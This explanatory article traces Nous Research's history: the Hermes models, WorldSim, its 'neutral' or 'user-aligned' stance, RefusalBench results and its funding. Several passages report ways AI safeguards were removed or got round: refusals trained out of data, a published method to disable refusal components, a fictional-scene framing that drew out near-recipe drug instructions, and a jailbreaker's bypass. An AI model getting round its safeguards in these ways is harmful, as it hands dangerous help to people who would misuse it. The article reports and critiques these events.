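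Malhotra had no part in YaRN. He says its developers were already working on context length when they joined, and that the Nous name brought them sponsored computing and a shared place to work. Peng and Quesnelle's ideas had started to spread by then. Meta's programming model Code Llama used a raised base, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Quesnelle's changing s. cebtenzzre and Quesnelle later added YaRN to llama.cpp, the program that let people run LLaMA on laptops, in *llama : implement YaRN RoPE scaling*. A fixed s is still a problem, and in July 2026 *Jet-Long* introduced another method that adjusts the scaling to the length of the text.

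### Capybara, Puffin and OpenHermes

Other projects also depended on one or two people. Malhotra says Nous brought in people whose ideas it believed in, let them work on what they liked, and occasionally checked on their progress.

An early member called LDJ led both Capybara and Puffin. For Capybara, LDJ and another Nous researcher developed Amplify-Instruct, a new way to generate synthetic data, and used it to build a dataset and train a series of models. For Puffin, LDJ tested whether less data would be enough by hand-picking small samples from the group's larger datasets. This followed the example of LIMA, a paper that reported good results from fine-tuning on only a few examples.

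Teknium ran Hermes almost alone after the first model, though he relied heavily on datasets that other people had published. He made OpenHermes to give everyone a version of Hermes without its unpublished data. He later replaced the Alpaca format with ChatML, which labels each message in a conversation with its speaker.

### One day on the server

By December 2023 outsiders could follow at least part of the server. AI News' *AI Discords Newsletter 12/3/2023* (2023) summarised a day's discussion on several AI servers. The summaries contain mistakes, such as expanding the common abbreviation LoRA incorrectly, so the message counts are more reliable than the descriptions. The newsletter covered eight Nous channels, none named after data synthesis, training or agents, and probably missed the private project channels.

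The eight channels had 572 messages, including 424 in the general channel and 107 in one for questions about language models. By comparison, the general channel on the server of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, had 26. The Nous channel for context-length research had only 13, which were about databases of linked facts, not RoPE.

Much of the talk was practical. Members compared models and discussed merging them, and one plan was to combine a chat model with a YaRN version of Mistral. Teknium and another user discussed how to avoid running out of memory when compressing a model with a program called AutoAWQ, and its author gave advice. Someone else offered free use of their graphics processors but warned of a possible fire risk.

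That day Teknium also announced Hermes Vision, a version of Hermes that accepted images as well as text. It could call functions in other software based on an image's contents. Teknium credited another member with adding the vision features. Users tried it straight away, and AI News reports that some soon complained about inaccurate answers and invented details.

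## From 2023 to now: public image and the turn into a company

Most people knew Nous Research through its model cards, social media posts and website rather than its Discord server. Malhotra told Practical AI that he and Teknium thought "nous", the Greek word for intellect, was a good name for an AI company. Hermes is the messenger of the gods in Greek myth, and the group kept to the theme. Its releases include Atropos, a training framework that shares its name with one of the Fates, and Psyche, which is Greek for soul. Psyche and an earlier project, DisTrO, are for training models over the internet. "Steering the Shoggoths", from June 2025, is named after monsters invented by H. P. Lovecraft, whose style Malhotra had once taught GPT-2 to copy.

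### Enthusiasts with a brand

In early 2024 Malhotra still presented Nous as a group of amateurs who had got lucky. He said people had asked about the "mystical" organisation behind the best open model, but he and Teknium had "just tried something". He called the group "the everyman", with no billionaires and no team of former Facebook staff. He also said other groups were doing similar work, and named KoboldAI and Pygmalion.

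This fits the first few weeks better than what followed. The people at Nous Research had once asked "what's benchmarks?", but within seven weeks of releasing their first Hermes, they were advertising their benchmark rankings. In the July 2023 model card for the Llama 2 Hermes, they announced that it ranked first on four tests in a public comparison and second on a fifth, and that it had taken the top position from the first Hermes.

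Nous began to treat its image as a separate project in March 2024, when it released an "Official Branding Booklet" on the "design & story of Nous". It is less clear who made the artwork. The data contributor huemin appears in the July 2023 card as "Huemin Art" and may well have made pictures for the group, but the card has no artwork credit.

An earlier version of Nous Research's website carried the slogan "Artificial intelligence made human". Labels such as "OUTPUT 96", each with a ten-digit seed, appeared beside the blocks of text. Image generators use a seed to set their random starting point, so the labels suggest that the site displayed AI-generated images, or at least imitated the look of a program that makes them.

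The group's chatbot also had a retro style. A VentureBeat reviewer liked its vintage fonts and its resemblance to an early computer terminal. By October 2026, the home page for Hermes Agent, the company's main product, was bright blue and showed an engraving of a winged figure with many arms. Nous Research was also offering one of its "famous neon signs" and a bundle of merchandise to a random Instagram follower. Its posts from that time include the captions "Nuns love Hermes" and "Unshackle yourself".

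### WorldSim

WorldSim, which Nous released in March 2024, did more than any other project to spread this style. Malhotra demonstrated it in San Francisco, and Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* includes part of the recording.

Malhotra reasoned that a language model has to learn how the world works to predict text about it, including, for example, that a ball thrown in the air will land. A large enough model can therefore describe an imaginary world fairly consistently. He thought of the helpful assistant as one character that this underlying "simulator" generates, and he wanted to talk to the simulator directly.

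Malhotra used Claude 3, a closed model from Anthropic, because he found it easier to coax out of the assistant role than GPT-4. Amanda Askell of Anthropic had published Claude's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and Malhotra noticed that it described the assistant in the third person. He wrote his own version, in which the assistant was in a "CLI mood" (a CLI, or command-line interface, is a screen where users type commands) and the human was now dealing with the simulator.

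He then typed ordinary commands for moving between folders, and Claude made up the folders. When he asked for a folder of companies, Claude listed Anthropic among them, went into it without being told to and found a classified section. Malhotra saw a program there called world_sim.exe and ran it. Claude printed a welcome to the "Anthropic World Simulator" and a list of commands for creating and destroying things. He created a universe and then Twitter. He had not given a date, so Claude started Twitter at the beginning of time, and the first tweet appeared 4.5 billion years later.

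Malhotra suggested that he had reached the simulator behind the assistant, "or at least some face of it". A simpler explanation is that Claude was continuing a story about a secret computer, and such a story would naturally include a hidden program. Malhotra did warn the audience not to expect the numbers it produced to be right.

WorldSim soon led to an offshoot called WebSim, in which a user types any made-up web address and Claude writes the page. Rob Haisfield built it with a co-founder he met through Malhotra. For Nous, WorldSim revived simulation, the work area that members of the Discord server had mostly neglected. It also brought the group attention for something other than a downloadable model. But WorldSim was an odd way to promote open AI, because it ran on Anthropic's model, although Nous had published the prompt and code.

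Nous later made other simulators, and even classed its ordinary chatbot as one in its list of releases. Nous Research's *Simulators* describes the aim as a game that brings AIs "into society as peers".

### From "uncensored" to "aligned to you"

In the July 2023 card, Nous promoted Hermes for long responses, fewer invented facts and an "absence of OpenAI censorship mechanisms". Malhotra explained the last of these to Practical AI as taking GPT-4's understanding of many topics without the safety training that made GPT-4 reject some of them.

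A year later Nous had made this a principle. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) call their model "neutrally-aligned" and say its training data encouraged it to follow instructions exactly. They contrast it with commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds. As before, they removed refusals from the data.

They argue that a language model can do very little by itself and affects the world only through the applications people build with it, so guardrails belong in those applications. Putting guardrails in the model, they argue, rules out whole lines of thinking in advance, including harmless ones. "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," they write.

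They use "neutral" to mean that the model adopts whatever worldview its system prompt describes. With an empty system prompt, the largest Hermes 3 does not necessarily behave like a helpful assistant. Someone who runs Hermes at home writes the system prompt and also asks the questions, but in a commercial app the developer writes the prompt and the customer may never see it. If their interests conflict, a model that follows its system prompt exactly will serve the developer's.

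By August 2025 the wording had become more personal. In the model card for *Hermes-4-14B*, Nous Research describes the model as "aligned to you". The announcement on the company's forum mentions a "legacy of user-aligned models", which applies the new wording to the earlier uncensored ones.

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RefusalBench, Nous's set of 166 hand-written prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals. Hermes 4 scored higher when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

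| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

Hermes 4 405B is a fine-tune of Llama 3.1, so the gap between their scores gives some idea of how much Nous's training changed. But scoring is reversed in three of the 32 categories (harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm), where a model earns credit by refusing. Nous had decided that some requests deserve a refusal whatever the user wants, which is the kind of judgement it criticised other companies for making. The combined score does not show how Hermes did in those three categories, which are the ones most people would want to know about.

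A later project is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because Nous itself chose the values to train into a model. According to the *Nous Blog*, the company trained Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model from Alibaba, to "reinforce Western values" and measured the change with 803 prompts.

### The safety objection

The main objection to releasing such models, which the two senators raised about LLaMA in 2023, is that a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The objection is stronger for Nous because it prefers to put guardrails in applications. Anyone who downloads Hermes also controls the application around it, so a person who wants to do harm can leave the guardrails out.

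Malhotra's remarks to Practical AI suggest one reply: refusals do not stop determined people. He said that anyone with the right words could get around the restrictions on even the most censored closed models. Refusals in open models are weaker still, because users can train them away, as Nous did, or disable them directly. Nous's researchers have published a method for finding and switching off the parts of a network that produce refusals. The argument is fair for skilled users but less convincing for everyone else, because Nous removes the refusals for them and publishes the result.

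The company also replies that AI's development "cannot be left solely in the hands of a few corporations and oligarchs", an argument VentureBeat quoted when Nous began to sell access to its models through an API. VentureBeat added that the approach had raised questions about responsible deployment, and that the models had some guardrails despite the "unrestricted" label. TWiT reports that Quesnelle, on the podcast Intelligent Machines, presented neutral alignment as an alternative to policies that users can't inspect. Someone could accept this argument and still think misuse is the greater danger. The two sides disagree partly about whether to be more afraid of a few companies controlling AI or of many people using it without limits.

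In November 2024, Nous tried out its own idea of where guardrails belong by launching Nous Chat, a public chatbot running Hermes 3. VentureBeat's reviewer asked the company why the chatbot had initially declined to explain how to make methamphetamine. Shivani Mitra replied that Nous had not modified the model, and that the cautious sentences came from its system prompt and were "common sense warnings rather than hard-stop rails".

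The safeguards on Nous's website were easy to get past. The reviewer asked for a detailed scene in a novel and got something close to a full recipe, and a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Prompter, soon bypassed them completely. Nous controlled the whole system and could have added stronger protection, such as a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. Instead, it relied on written instructions to a model trained to go along with its users.

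### Four founders and a seed round

According to Wikipedia, Malhotra, Mitra, Quesnelle and Teknium formally founded the company in 2023. In February 2024 Malhotra said Nous had "very recently" become a C corporation, the usual legal form for an American company that wants outside investors.

Public sources barely record what Mitra did. The 2025 version of the Wikipedia article lists Quesnelle as chief executive, Malhotra as head of behaviour and Teknium as head of post-training (everything done to a model after its base training), but gives no title for Mitra. Mitra's emails to VentureBeat about Nous Chat covered the guardrails and planned features such as web search. The emails show that Mitra spoke for the company in late 2024, but they show nothing about the founding.

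The other titles have changed. Latent Space introduced Malhotra as chief executive in spring 2024, possibly by mistake. By October 2026 the chief executive was Dillon Rolnick, whom the Hermes 4 team had thanked a year earlier for comments on their report.

Nous Research raised its first investment, a $5.2 million seed round, in January 2024. A seed round is an early sale of shares to get a company started. CypherHunter's *on Jan 10, 2024, Nous Research raised $5.2 million* lists Distributed Global and OSS Capital as the lead investors. Several individuals also invested, including Balaji Srinivasan, Vipul Ved Prakash of Together AI and Chris Prucha of Notion.

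A few weeks later the hosts of Practical AI asked Malhotra where the company would go next. He answered "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks), then said he was joking. He admitted that going from a volunteer group to a business brought new pressures, but said Nous would not let them hinder its open work. He said the company was "not really looking to suddenly make like a closed Hermes". It would sell tools that made the open Hermes more effective, and these would have to be good enough that people might want to pay for them. This was a statement of intent and did not bind the company or its investors.

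### Has Nous kept the models open?

So far, Nous has continued to publish its models' weights, including those of Hermes 3 and Hermes 4. In July 2025 it also released the Hermes 3 dataset, whereas it had kept part of the data for the first Hermes private. Its paid API is a convenient way to run models that people can also download.

Malhotra had also said that Nous would not sell anything made with GPT-4's outputs and would wait for a strong model with permissive terms. Teknium and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that fits this description, for some of the Hermes 4 data. But they also kept much of the Hermes 3 data, and the Hermes 3 report says only that the team favoured conversations from "the strongest models". The models Nous now charges for may therefore still be trained partly on the outputs of closed models.

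The company needed much more money than the hobby project did. Training the largest Hermes 4 model took 71,616 processor-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, compared with a little over 400 on older, slower chips for the first Hermes.

In April 2025 the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm provided almost all of a $50 million funding round. Fortune (2025) reported a "token valuation" of $1 billion, meaning that the investors priced the project by its crypto tokens. Nous was using the Solana blockchain to coordinate training across many people's machines. Quesnelle had explained the motive for that work the previous September, in Peng, Quesnelle and Midha's *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (2024). He asked what would happen if Meta stopped releasing Llama models, which he called an "existential threat". Nous lacked the 20,000 processors it would need to make its own models, but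 it had a large community willing to lend processors.

### Hermes Agent and the 2026 round

In February 2026 the company released Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, remembers past projects and writes down reusable skills as it works. It is free under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and users can choose which model it runs on. According to *5.1亿！Hermes开发商被曝新融资，估值冲上百亿* (茄子, 2026), Hermes Agent processed 271 billion tokens on 9 May through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many models. That put it first on the service, ahead of its rival OpenClaw.

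In July, The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026) repeated a TechCrunch report that the company was finalising a round of "at least $75 million" at a valuation of $1.5 billion. That amount was a minimum from unfinished talks, and in October Rolnick announced the final amount, $90 million, in a note on the company's website. Dina (2026), in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*, names Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's investment fund M12 among the investors. The $1.5 billion valuation comes from the Wall Street Journal, and Nous has not confirmed it.

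Nous says people have cloned Hermes Agent more than 24 million times, while the Journal reported over 22 million downloads. One person or automated system can make many copies, so neither figure is a count of users. Nous estimates that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of all tokens AI models process worldwide. The company will spend the new money on a version for businesses, which fits what Malhotra said in 2024 about selling tools.

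Rolnick kept some of the old underdog tone. "Somehow, $90 million is modest in modern fundraising," he wrote, adding that Nous had always done more with less.

### What Nous says it is for

Under "Future Plans" in the July 2023 model card, Nous said it planned to add more high-quality data and find better ways to filter out low-quality data. The card did not state a mission, but by early 2024 Malhotra was saying that people should "take the power back" and run models at home, offline.

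The earlier Nous website gave the mission as advancing "human rights and freedoms" by spreading open-source language models and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". In late 2026, the home page still has a heading about human rights and freedoms, but the goal is now "open access to intelligence", and the word "unrestricted" no longer appears. Nous argues there that ordinary people should have powerful AI, not only a "privileged few". Access no longer has to mean running a model at home, as the same page advertises two weeks' free use of a model from the Chinese company Tencent through Nous's own paid service, Nous Portal.

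The company's account of its origins has also become grander. According to Dina's summary of Rolnick's note, Nous formed in 2023 to resist a trend towards centralised, walled-off AI, and began by tuning Llama models to follow each user's views. The card from that July partly supports this, since Nous was already advertising freedom from OpenAI's restrictions. But Malhotra had said earlier that he and Teknium wanted a better model than Alpaca, and that there was no real organisation until strangers asked to join.
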